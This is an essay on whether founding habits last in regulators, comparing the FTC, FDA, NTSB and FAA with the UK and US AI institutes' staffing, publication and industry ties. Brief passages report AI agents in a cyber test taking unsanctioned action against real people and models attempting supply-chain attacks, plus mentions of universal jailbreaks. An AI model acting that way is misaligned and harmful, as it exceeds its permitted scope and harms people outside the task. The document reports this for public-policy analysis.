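A founding team's previous employers are also linked to the new firm's strategy and chances of growth, according to a summary by UCSB (the University of California, Santa Barbara) of Beckman's research on Silicon Valley start-ups. Beckman distinguished firms that explore new ideas from firms that refine existing ones. Founders who had all worked at the same company could agree quickly on how to do things, which suits refinement, while founders from different companies had more ideas to combine.

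Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, in a related study of more than 170 start-ups, teams whose members had worked for different employers and had different skills tended to succeed sooner. Start-ups were also more likely to go public after adding senior managers, and even after losing the founder. This fits the earlier finding that a new chief executive does less harm than a new employment model, but the causation may also run the other way, since a firm about to go public can attract better managers.

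People keep picking up habits after they join. Tilcsik (2014), in *Imprint-environment Fit and Performance*, followed professionals at two information technology firms and interviewed some of them. The employees performed best when the firm's current fortunes resembled those at the time they joined, whether they had joined in good times or hard ones.

Rotman School of Management explains that joining a firm at either extreme of its fortunes can be a disadvantage because extreme conditions are usually rare, so what a new employee learns in them seldom applies later. Suppose a firm's fortunes are rated from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), and over ten years it has one year at 1, two at 2, four at 3, two at 4 and one at 5. Somebody who joined in a year rated 3 will on average be 0.8 points away from the conditions they learned in, compared with 2 points for somebody who joined in a year rated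 1 or 5.

An earlier dissertation, *Remembrance of Things Past* (Tilcsik, 2012), made a similar argument about a newcomer's first place in the network of colleagues. For example, a habit of relying on a few close contacts could help in one later job and hurt in another.

These effects on individuals become features of an organisation only if the people stay, train others or set the terms of a job. AI institutes have high turnover and their staff can easily find other work, so setting the terms of a job may matter most.

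### Lawyers and economists at the Federal Trade Commission

With older regulators, we can see which profession was there first and how long it kept its influence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, opened in 1915. President Woodrow Wilson wanted a body of experts to investigate industries and publish the facts. The FTC took over an existing bureau that wrote such reports, so economists had a strong position at the start. But Congress also gave the agency power to bring cases.

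According to Pautler's *A History of the FTC's Bureau of Economics* (2015), a panel of three economists and three lawyers reviewed legal cases in the early years of the Federal Trade Commission. By 1925 the panel was smaller and had no economists. The agency had about four lawyers for each economist in the early 1920s and at least ten by the 1950s.

Pautler was an economist and manager at the FTC for more than 35 years, and his history shows some exasperation that economists had to fight for their place there. In 1955, on a management consultant's advice, the agency moved its antitrust economists into a legal bureau, where they worked for the lawyers. A new chief economist, Willard Mueller, had reunited the economists in one bureau by 1961. Even then they worked almost entirely on mergers, apparently because the lawyer in charge of other antitrust cases saw no value in economics.

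The cases reflected this. About 89% of the 614 competition cases the FTC began between 1960 and 1964 concerned price discrimination. The FTC often opened these cases after a business wrote in to complain about a rival or supplier. Economists tended to dislike them, and later argued that they mostly harmed the small firms the law was supposed to protect.

The big change came around 1969, when a group led by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and an American Bar Association panel both published harsh reviews of the FTC. A new chairman, Caspar Weinberger, reportedly fired 18 of the agency's 31 top staff. In his 1980 book *Regulatory Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Robert Katzmann studied what followed. Only 20 of the 170 lawyers in the FTC's competition bureau in 1975 had been there before 1970. Pitofsky's review of the book, *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy*, calls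 that figure almost unmatched among regulators.

By the mid-1970s economists had a formal role in choosing all kinds of cases. Price discrimination made up only 6% of the competition cases begun between 1975 and 1979. The mass replacement of staff can't fully explain this decline, because the share had already dropped to 57% in the late 1960s, before the old lawyers left. Economists' arguments and changing ideas about competition had already begun to affect which cases were brought.

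Katzmann thought the two professions disagreed partly because of their careers. Lawyers wanted trial experience, which they could take to a private firm, while economists earned other economists' respect by opposing needless interference in markets. Pitofsky, then an FTC commissioner, doubted that the incentives were so different, since many economists left for consulting firms that also valued litigation experience. Either way, the staff responded to their professions outside the agency as well as to the agency's traditions.

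The lawyers kept economists out of most case selection for about 45 years. This practice began when the agency was already several years old, and it replaced an arrangement closer to what Wilson had wanted, so it is not a clear case of a founding effect. The agency's work had changed, and an agency that must win in court needs lawyers, whoever its founders hired. Continuing pressure therefore explains the lawyers' leading role better than the founders' hiring does. It is less clear that winning in court required keeping economists away from the choice of cases, so their exclusion may have been an imprint.

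Economists never took control of the agency, and their influence, perhaps greatest when one of them chaired it in the early 1980s, faded after 1989. Their recommendations affected decisions on mergers between competitors from 1982 to 2000, but counted for less than the lawyers'. They kept a separate bureau that could send its own view to the commissioners, and Pautler thinks their role would have been much more fragile without it. An AI institute that wants biologists or social scientists to keep their influence under a future director might do better to let them send their own views to its leaders than to hire a few more.

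### Chemists and doctors at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began with scientists and still depends on them, though on a different kind. It traces its leadership back to chemists employed by the Department of Agriculture from 1862, more than four decades before Congress passed a general food and drug law for them to enforce. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist who campaigned for that law, expected chemists to be in charge. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018) describes a plan in which chemists would test products and explain any violations to the makers, who would then correct them.

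Lyman Kebler, the head of Wiley's new drug laboratory, came from industry. He had been chief chemist at the drug company Smith Kline and French and was an expert at detecting adulterated drugs. According to FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, one of his first investigations found that the government's own testing chemicals were impure. He led the drug work for about twenty years and publicly warned of problems with the drug supply.

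In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* recounts that FDA staff found exactly the ingredients the manufacturer had listed, one of which was poisonous. Chemistry could show whether a medicine matched its label, but not whether it would hurt a patient. At the time, the agency had 239 inspectors and chemists.

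The next year Congress required companies to test new drugs for safety before selling them and to send the results to the FDA. More than 1,200 applications arrived in the first year, and the FDA needed people to judge them. James Durrett, a physician and professor of public health, had taken over the drug office in 1928, and most of his successors were also medically trained. By the late 1940s the office was called the Division of Medicine.

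So the chemists' lead in drug regulation lasted about 25 years. It weakened when the agency needed to know what a drug did to the body as well as what was in it, and the 1938 law made the change hard to reverse. The team around Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held back the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s, still included chemists alongside pharmacologists. Warsh (2018) places Kelsey, who had trained in pharmacology and medicine, in a new wave of highly specialised government staff.

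A different tradition lasted longer at the top of the agency. George Larrick became chief inspector in 1939 and rose to commissioner by 1954, according to FDA's *George Larrick*. In January 1966 the government instead appointed an outsider, the public health official James Goddard. Congress had been criticising the agency on many subjects, and Goddard reorganised it. FDA's *James Goddard* reports that many senior officials resigned or retired during the reorganisation. Most commissioners since then have been physicians.

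The broader reliance on scientists has lasted for the FDA's whole history. In *Reputation and Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers an explanation other than inertia. He argues that the agency's influence over drug companies and doctors rests partly on its reputation for scientific accuracy, and that this influence in turn strengthens the reputation. A commissioner who replaced the scientists with loyal generalists would reduce the agency's power. This is closer to path dependence than to an imprint, because each respected decision makes the next scientific appointment more worthwhile.

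A profession can keep its formal place in an agency while the agency loses many of that profession's most experienced members. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that many talented people left the FDA during George W. Bush's presidency and that the damage would take a long time to repair. In Asterisk, a former employee of the FDA's drug centre describes a more recent wave of layoffs and resignations.

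### The start-up inside the British government

The UK institute's first staff came from the government's 2023 AI taskforce. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and in June appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published a newspaper essay warning about the race to build ever more powerful AI. When he arrived, he found only one researcher in the department with experience of the most advanced models.

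Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government". It recruited specialists directly from AI companies and universities, worked to very short deadlines and reported to the Prime Minister. In 2024 and 2025, the institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, partly by adding a special allowance to a civil-service salary. That is generous for the civil service, but a frontier developer can offer several times as much.

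Three years later, the AI Security Institute still says it was designed "like a startup in the government", and several of its early leaders are still there.

| Role | Early holder | Holder in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth, technology investor | The same |
| Director | Oliver Ilott, civil servant | Adam Beaumont (interim), from the intelligence agency GCHQ |
| Technology lead | Jade Leung, from OpenAI | The same |
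| Research lead | Yarin Gal, from the University of Oxford | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, from Oxford and Google DeepMind |

The same people still hold some of these posts, so we can't yet tell whether the first holders' approach will outlast them. Any continuity under Hogarth may just reflect how Hogarth has always worked. The next chair will be a harder test, particularly if a minister chooses a career official or a retired general.

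The two posts that have changed hands give a little evidence of continuity. Both directors came from government, and the research leads have all come from universities or AI companies. But one would also expect someone with Beaumont's background after a minister changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security", so the appointment may reflect the new mission more than the first director's influence.

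The institute had about 30 technical researchers in the spring of 2024 and has more than 100 now, so at least two-thirds have joined since, even if nobody from the first group has left. Any influence the first recruits had must already have passed through several rounds of hiring. Beaumont wrote at the end of 2025 that the institute had taken steps that year to "refine our culture", which suggests its leaders don't regard the original culture as fixed.

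The institute has had plenty of money throughout. Besides its budget, it has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. If Tilcsik's result applies here, the early recruits have so far worked in the conditions that suit them, and a long period of spending cuts might be harder for them than for people hired during it. This is a guess based on evidence from two technology firms, and researchers in a government institute could react differently.

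### Leadership of the American institute

The US institute was set up inside NIST, which had employed measurement scientists for over a century and had its own standards for appointments. In February 2024, the Commerce Department chose Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser at the White House, as the institute's first director. Elham Tabassi, an experienced NIST scientist, became chief technology officer.

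Paul Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety caused the most trouble. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment. The unnamed staff objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI, and they feared for NIST's reputation for objectivity. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the appointment the following month.

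Few people had tested advanced models by then, and many of those who had were worried about where the technology was heading. A government that ruled them out would have had few candidates left. Still, the objection had some basis, because NIST's influence depends on companies trusting its measurements, much as the FDA's depends on a reputation for accuracy. Some NIST staff thought that hiring someone who had publicly stated fears about AI would put that trust at risk.

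Kelly left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, and later joined Anthropic. Also in February, American news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of employees still on probation. New federal employees are usually on probation for a year or two, when they are easier to dismiss. In an agency founded fifteen months earlier, nearly everyone hired from outside could still have been on probation. A young public body may therefore lose staff more easily than an old one, and its first recruits may go before they can pass on their habits.

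Leadership became even less stable in 2026. The institute's director was "hired and then fired within days" in April, according to ABC News. The next director, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his resignation was confirmed on 20 July, and *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) notes that nobody gave a reason. In early November the head of NIST was still serving as the institute's acting director.

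The three directors thus stayed for about a year, a few days and three months. A change of president and disputes within one administration are the simplest explanation. Burton and Beckman's findings could also point to the first director's background, since a White House adviser is an unusual choice to lead a laboratory of testers, but three cases are too few to show this. If anything from the founding survives in the director's job, it is political leaders' power to choose the director and remove that person at will, which follows from the institute's legal basis rather than from anything Kelly did.

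The rapid changes at the top may also have left the technical staff with more influence over daily work. A leader who stays for three months can cancel a project but would struggle to redesign how an institute tests models. The public accounts mention only "departures", so without records of who has left below director level, it is unclear whether the original testers are still there to carry on their methods.

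### Habit or a shortage of skills?

Hiring from AI companies is more likely to reflect a continuing need for expertise than an imprint of 2023, when both governments were in a hurry. The companies still build the most capable models and employ most of the people who know how to get the best performance out of one.

Comparing the institutes supports this view. Leung, Irving and Christiano had all worked at OpenAI, although two different governments hired them on different terms. The small number of people with the right experience explains this better than shared habits, which neither institute had formed yet. Personal contacts probably helped too, since researchers who worry about AI risks form a small community and tend to know each other.

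The start-up model is more likely to be a lasting effect of how the British body was founded. The United States faced the same shortage of skills in the same month, but put its testers inside a standards agency under a political appointee, with much less money. Britain could have done something similar, but chose an outside chair, special pay and unusual freedom to recruit. It has kept that model through a change of government, mission and director. Competition for staff could explain why ministers keep the higher pay, but it explains less well why they keep an investor as chair or why the body still uses the language of a start-up after three years.

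The FDA's early history suggests that recruiting first from industry need not commit an oversight body to doing so later. Kebler, the first industry recruit, came from a drug company in 1903, but several heads of the drug office from the late 1920s to the 1950s came from medical schools, including those at Tennessee, Yale and Georgetown. The agency could hire them once universities were producing people who could judge a drug's effects.

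People still left the FDA for industry, however. *The Intersections of Industry with the Health Research Enterprise* cites a study in which 15 of 55 FDA cancer-drug reviewers later worked or consulted for the industry. Even an agency that hires many people from universities shares a labour market with the companies it oversees.

AI may take longer to reach that stage, because few universities can afford to train or even run models as large as the companies' own. The British institute has the computing power to teach more testers itself, and private evaluators such as METR are another source of experienced people. If the institute still recruits mainly from two or three companies once good candidates are common elsewhere, it will more likely be out of habit than need.

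## Do early habits of publication last?

An agency that tests products for the government will eventually get a result that somebody powerful would rather keep private. Two older American agencies have faced this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a law that requires it to publish, while the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, had only its reputation to rely on.

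### An accident board and a battery additive

The NTSB investigates serious transport accidents and publishes its findings on their causes. It opened in 1967, but the duty to publish dates from 1926, when Congress told the Commerce Department to investigate air crashes and make the causes public. At first the department released general statistics but withheld its findings on individual crashes. It stopped withholding them in 1931, after a crash in Kansas killed Knute Rockne, a hugely popular football coach, and the public wanted to know why. In 1934 Congress required a public statement of the probable cause of fatal crashes. The NTSB's earliest predecessor therefore began with a habit of secrecy about individual crashes, which lasted about five years.

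In its early years, the NTSB relied on the Department of Transportation for money and administrative support. The department also contained the FAA, whose decisions the board often had to examine. After the DC-10 cargo-door failure over Windsor, the board publicly recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA did not require these changes, and the board's warning was on the public record after the Paris crash. In 1975 Congress took the board out of the department, reasoning that investigators can't properly examine a department they belong to.

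The law now protects publication in several ways. The board must make its accident reports available to the public, and it sends its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the White House. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may come from one party. Companies get some protection too, because nobody can use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, and the board may not release recordings of pilots' voices, only the relevant parts of a transcript. Airlines and manufacturers supply much of the expertise in an investigation, and they would probably be more guarded without these limits.

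President Trump dismissed the vice-chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, despite members' fixed terms. The board still held three days of public hearings that summer on the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington. It has been open for decades, but the law has required this for just as long, so its openness reflects continuing legal pressure rather than an imprint from its founding.

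The Bureau of Standards had no such law. It had tested battery additives since the 1920s and found none that worked. Around 1950 Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, was selling a powder called AD-X2 that supposedly revived worn-out car batteries, and many customers insisted it worked. The Bureau tested it and found that it made no useful difference. In March 1953 the new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, and complained that its scientists ignored "the play of the market place".

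Scientific societies protested, newspapers covered the story, and hundreds of the Bureau's staff reportedly threatened to resign. In April Weeks let Astin stay on while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. Weeks made the reinstatement permanent in August, and the Academy's committee backed the Bureau that autumn. Astin remained director until 1969.

Weeks had the power to remove Astin, but outside support saved Astin's job. That support was easier to find because the Bureau's low opinion of additives was already public, so removing its director could not suppress it. It also helped that another laboratory could repeat the test with some old batteries and a packet of powder. Outsiders have no equivalent way to check a secret test of an unreleased AI model.

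### What the UK institute said it would publish

Britain's first plans focused more on sharing results between governments than on informing the public. A policy paper from the UK government's November 2023 summit described a plan to share test results, if this could happen safely, with other countries where the developer would release the model. Publishing anything on AI risks still felt new. In its third progress report, in February 2024, UK AISI (the abbreviation the institute has used under both its names) called it an "unusual decision" to have published a discussion paper on them before the summit.

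UK AISI set out its rules soon afterwards in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate the tests. It would publish a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary or sensitive information and anything related to national security.

The first results followed in May. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes them as "headline results" from tests in April on publicly available models. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute would not say which models or companies it had tested. The institute referred to the models by colour names.

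This anonymity lasted about six months. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release, and in December they published another on OpenAI's o1.

### Counting the reports

UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists the institute's posts up to 26 October 2026, which allows a rough count. The count for the US institute covers assessments of particular models, grouped by year of testing.

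| Year | UK institute: all posts | UK institute: posts naming a tested model | US institute: assessments of American models | US institute: assessments of Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026 | 41 (to 26 October) | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The second column includes news of grants and partnerships as well as research. The third includes only posts that name a model in the title or summary, so it misses results further down the page. Joint reports appear under both institutes. Some British posts have no date, but their position in the list shows which year they belong to.

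The UK institute's output has grown, though more slowly than its technical staff, so each researcher probably accounts for fewer posts than before.

The institute's original policy of publishing a selection of its results has lasted. Beaumont wrote in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models. The titles and summaries of its posts up to then name only five, o1 and four versions of Claude. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published that month, used two years of tests to describe how quickly models as a group were improving at cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and software engineering. The public can therefore learn from results that the institute has never published model by model.

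UK AISI named the models it tested more often in 2026, mostly in results on cyberattacks. It reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. In July, it gave results for two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

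The institute has even published an account of its own failure, which suggests that it does not publish only to advertise its successes. In the summer or early autumn of 2026, it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It then published a post on the security changes it had made, followed by an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on).

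### Tools that other people use

The habit of releasing software started almost as early. In spring 2024 the institute released Inspect, a library for running tests on AI models and scoring the answers. A tester can use it to ask a model hundreds of questions, or to give it tools and a longer task, without writing all the code from scratch. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* listed start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments among Inspect's intended users.

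In November 2024 the institute added dozens of ready-made tests, which loosened its early rule about confidential methods. It has since released software for running risky agents in sealed-off environments, testing ways to control them, and reading the long records they leave. In June 2026 it began to release parts of the internal systems behind its evaluations.

The open release of Inspect looks more like path dependence than an imprint. Each outside user gives the institute another reason to maintain the software, and each addition to it attracts more users. The release is also hard to reverse, because people keep their copies. But a minister could still keep a particular result private without changing Inspect, so releasing the tools protects public access to the methods much better than access to the findings.

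### The American record before the halt

From the start, the US institute published both guidance on how to test models and results for particular models. It has kept publishing guidance under all three of its names. NIST lists a second public draft of guidelines from the institute's original period, later documents on the statistics of AI tests and on monitoring models after release, and a 2026 guide to handling incidents during training and testing. NIST drafts technical guidance and asks for comments in every field, so the institute probably got this habit from its parent agency.

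The results changed sooner. The joint December 2024 report on o1 is the last full assessment of an American model on NIST's list. The closest thing since is a 2025 notice about the institute's work with American developers. The reports on Chinese models began in 2025, when CAISI (the US institute's abbreviation at the time) said that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones and that their censorship and security flaws could pose risks. CAISI next assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only a modest improvement on one of those DeepSeek models.

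The shift towards Chinese models therefore came well before the halt of June 2026. After the change of president, people expected the institute to turn from safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it went on testing models and publishing. In early May 2026 its director, Chris Fall, announced more testing with companies and praised "independent, rigorous measurement science".

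### The halt in June 2026

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The institute could keep testing models and working with other agencies. The halt was supposed to be temporary, while the government carried out Trump's 2 June order on advanced AI. The halt came as officials were growing more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

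Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. The order also changed who controls the results. Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the head of the NSA now decides when to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers.

But the US institute did not stop publishing altogether:

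- On 17 July it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June, after the halt began.
- On 23 July it and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.
- It later published on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.
- In the autumn it put out the guide to incidents and a draft on measuring uplift.

So either the halt never applied to Chinese models, or officials relaxed it within about six weeks. It is hard to say which without the text of the instruction. ABC News reported in November that the institute had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, but accurate enough for assessments of American models.

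The reports still used American models for comparison. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then some seven months old, and about as good at cyberattacks as Opus 4.6. Six days later, the text of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 only with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" as a group. On a simulated company network, those models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps of an attack on average, while Kimi K3 completed 17. The change may reflect a new rule about naming American models, or the editors' preference in a short joint report.

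The reports on Chinese models also became narrower. The main findings on GLM-5.2 cover its abilities, its safeguards and its resistance to attack, but not censorship, which had been prominent in the first DeepSeek report. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked why officials had blocked the assessment reports and whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Khanna (2026) noted that, under the administration's own *AI Action Plan*, the institute was to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the results.

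Khanna wanted an answer by 1 September. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

The stated reason for the halt doesn't explain the missing censorship findings. A hacker or a terrorist gains nothing from learning that a chatbot repeats Beijing's view of Taiwan. The institute may have stopped testing for censorship, or decided that the subject mattered less than cyberattacks.

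The claim that the secrecy is temporary has also become less convincing. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some parts of a testing framework may be sensitive, such as the exact level of ability that triggers a review, but it is less clear why the public can't see the rest.

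### The arguments for secrecy

The case for secrecy is reasonable, and the UK institute accepted much of it from the beginning. If testers publish a prompt that gets a model to help someone grow a dangerous virus, anyone can use it until the developer fixes the problem. Even a score alone could help an attacker choose between models.

The usual reply is that testers can publish a finding without explaining how to reproduce it, and can wait for a fix before publishing. The UK institute does this. It has reported that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that get round a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. It told the public that the weaknesses existed and gave the companies the details of how they worked.

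Deciding whether to publish comparative scores is harder, because the scores themselves are sensitive. But once a model is on sale, attackers can test it themselves, so a published score only saves them some time. The argument for secrecy is stronger when testers see more of a model than customers do. In the Kimi K3 comparison, for example, the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

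The American pattern would be odd if danger were the main concern. Developers can repair a closed model after release or block an abusive customer, but they can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Yet four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights, the US institute published its finding that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. A defender of the policy could say that companies needed the warning before they adopted Kimi K3, and that the strongest American models are more dangerous. But the need to warn companies is also a good argument for publishing on American models.

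Testers have another reason to withhold details. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them, which raises its score without making it safer. Schools handle the same problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam secret, and AI testers can do something similar. The Kimi K3 assessment used a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University alongside the simulated network. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 32% to 24% on the public tasks and by 17 steps to 11 on the network. The agreement between the two tests is some reassurance that nobody had trained the model specifically for one of them.

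Companies also have trade secrets, and under voluntary agreements they can refuse to hand over the next model if they dislike what testers published about the last one. This is probably the most serious objection for an institute with no legal powers, but the British record offers some evidence against it. The UK institute published its report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and was testing a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 a year later. It may have kept that access partly by choosing carefully what to publish. Its September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra is a harder case, because it reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

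### What outsiders lose

Budd's argument for publishing is mostly practical. Other researchers can build on the results, people who design tests can improve them, and businesses can avoid insecure products. He gives the institute's work on DeepSeek as an example of helping businesses in this way. In his letter, he asks the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible".

Publication also lets outsiders judge how officials use the evidence. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the US institute seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Because the results are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether they supported the controls.

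A compromise like the NTSB's might answer some of the companies' concerns. A law could require a public summary of each test, keep the detailed methods private, and bar the summary's use in lawsuits. This would suit AI less well than air crashes, because the NTSB usually investigates after an accident the public already knows about, while an AI institute often has to report possible harms from a product the company is about to sell.

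### Why the two institutes went different ways

The law alone doesn't explain the difference. Neither institute has a duty to publish like the NTSB's. That allowed the White House to halt the American institute's reports, and a British minister could do the same just as easily, but this hasn't happened so far.

Size explains some of the difference in how much the two institutes publish. Transformer counts part of a loan on top of the US institute's usual $10 million, which brings its funding for the year to about $15 million. On that figure, the UK institute has almost six times as much money, as well as more than three times the staff. But the US institute assessed a series of Chinese models, so a shortage of people can't be why it published nothing comparable on American ones.

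The two bodies also write for different readers. The UK institute has to persuade foreign companies to give it access and foreign governments to listen, and good public research helps with both. The US institute's most important readers are officials in its own government, who can get its results without publication. Companies also publish some of the UK institute's findings. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute.

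The US institute publishes on Chinese models, but its last full public assessment of an American model came a month before Trump took office. The most likely explanation is political, since the administration wants American companies to beat Chinese ones. Concern about dangerous models may well have been sincere in June 2026, but it can't explain a gap that had already lasted about eighteen months.

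In 1953, protests got a dismissed director reinstated. The 2026 halt has also drawn objections from both parties in Congress, and OpenAI had called for a stronger institute only days before it, but reports on American models have not resumed. An unpublished report attracts less press attention than a dismissed scientist, and this time the objectors can't produce the missing result themselves.

The UK institute's openness has survived a change of government and a change of mission, so it is one of the better candidates for a founding habit that lasts. But no British minister seems to have tried to stop it, and most of the models it reports on come from companies based in California or China. Britain's closest equivalent to a national champion is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company. None of the titles or summaries on the institute's list names a Google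 model, though that may only reflect which models seemed most urgent or what each company had agreed to. Publishing an unflattering report on a Google model would test the habit more than anything the institute has published so far.

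## Do early ties to AI companies last?

The British and American institutes need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, so the obvious danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. The two best-known theories of capture differ on whether it begins when a regulator is founded, and therefore on what will happen to early ties to AI companies.

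### Two theories of capture

*Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), by the political scientist Marver Bernstein, describes a life cycle in which American regulatory commissions are gradually captured by the industries they regulate. Reformers campaign for years to get a law passed. The new commission is vigorous but inexperienced, and often treats the industry as an opponent. Then the reformers move on to other causes, while the industry's lawyers continue to deal with the commission. It comes to value good relations with them and, in old age, mainly protects the companies.

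The economist George Stigler doubted that regulators usually start out vigorous and weaken later. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it to benefit themselves, for example by keeping out competitors. They can do this because a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than a large public with little at stake. Suppose a licensing rule costs 50 million customers $2 a year each and gains five companies $20 million each. Each company would hire a lobbyist to defend the rule, while very few customers would write a letter to save $2.

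| | Ties at the founding | Ties later | What would loosen them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bernstein** | Distant, even hostile | Closer as public attention fades | A scandal that brings attention back |
| **Stigler** | Close | Close while the industry stays organised | A rival interest with as much at stake |
| **Imprinting** | Whatever the founders arranged | Much the same, even after the reason has gone | A new sensitive period |

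Stigler thought the industry's interest keeps ties in place, so they exert continuing pressure. Neither he nor Bernstein expected ties to last simply because founders had chosen them.

Close ties also don't prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that people diagnose capture too readily. They want evidence that the industry itself pushed policy away from the public interest. It is a problem if a regulator borrows a company's engineers because it can't afford its own, but that doesn't by itself show capture.

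### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

In the 1940s, the predecessor of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began appointing manufacturers' engineers to check designs and certify aircraft on its behalf, and Congress wrote the practice into law in 1950. One of these engineers might check and approve the calculations for a wing part in the government's name while being paid by the company that made the wing.

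For decades, the government itself chose the engineers who acted for the FAA. Under a rule issued in 2005, the FAA began to authorise whole companies instead, and it gave Boeing this authority in 2009. Boeing then chose which of its employees would act for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. The Boeing unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen.

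Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off new flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the FAA had left much of the work of approving the aircraft to Boeing. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to this kind of fault and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role saw a potential for undue pressure from the company.

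Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each employee Boeing selects and assign its own safety advisers to the unit, and it can fine managers who interfere. But Congress kept delegation, which it had expanded three weeks before the first crash. In 2019, the FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, then returned part of that job to Boeing in September 2025.

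The basic arrangement has lasted about eighty years, through a new agency and two disasters. The original reason for it, a shortage of public engineers, never went away. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Europe's aviation safety agency, which opened in 2003 with a very different history, also relies heavily on manufacturers' approved design organisations. The shortage explains both cases better than an imprint left by the habits of American officials in the 1940s.

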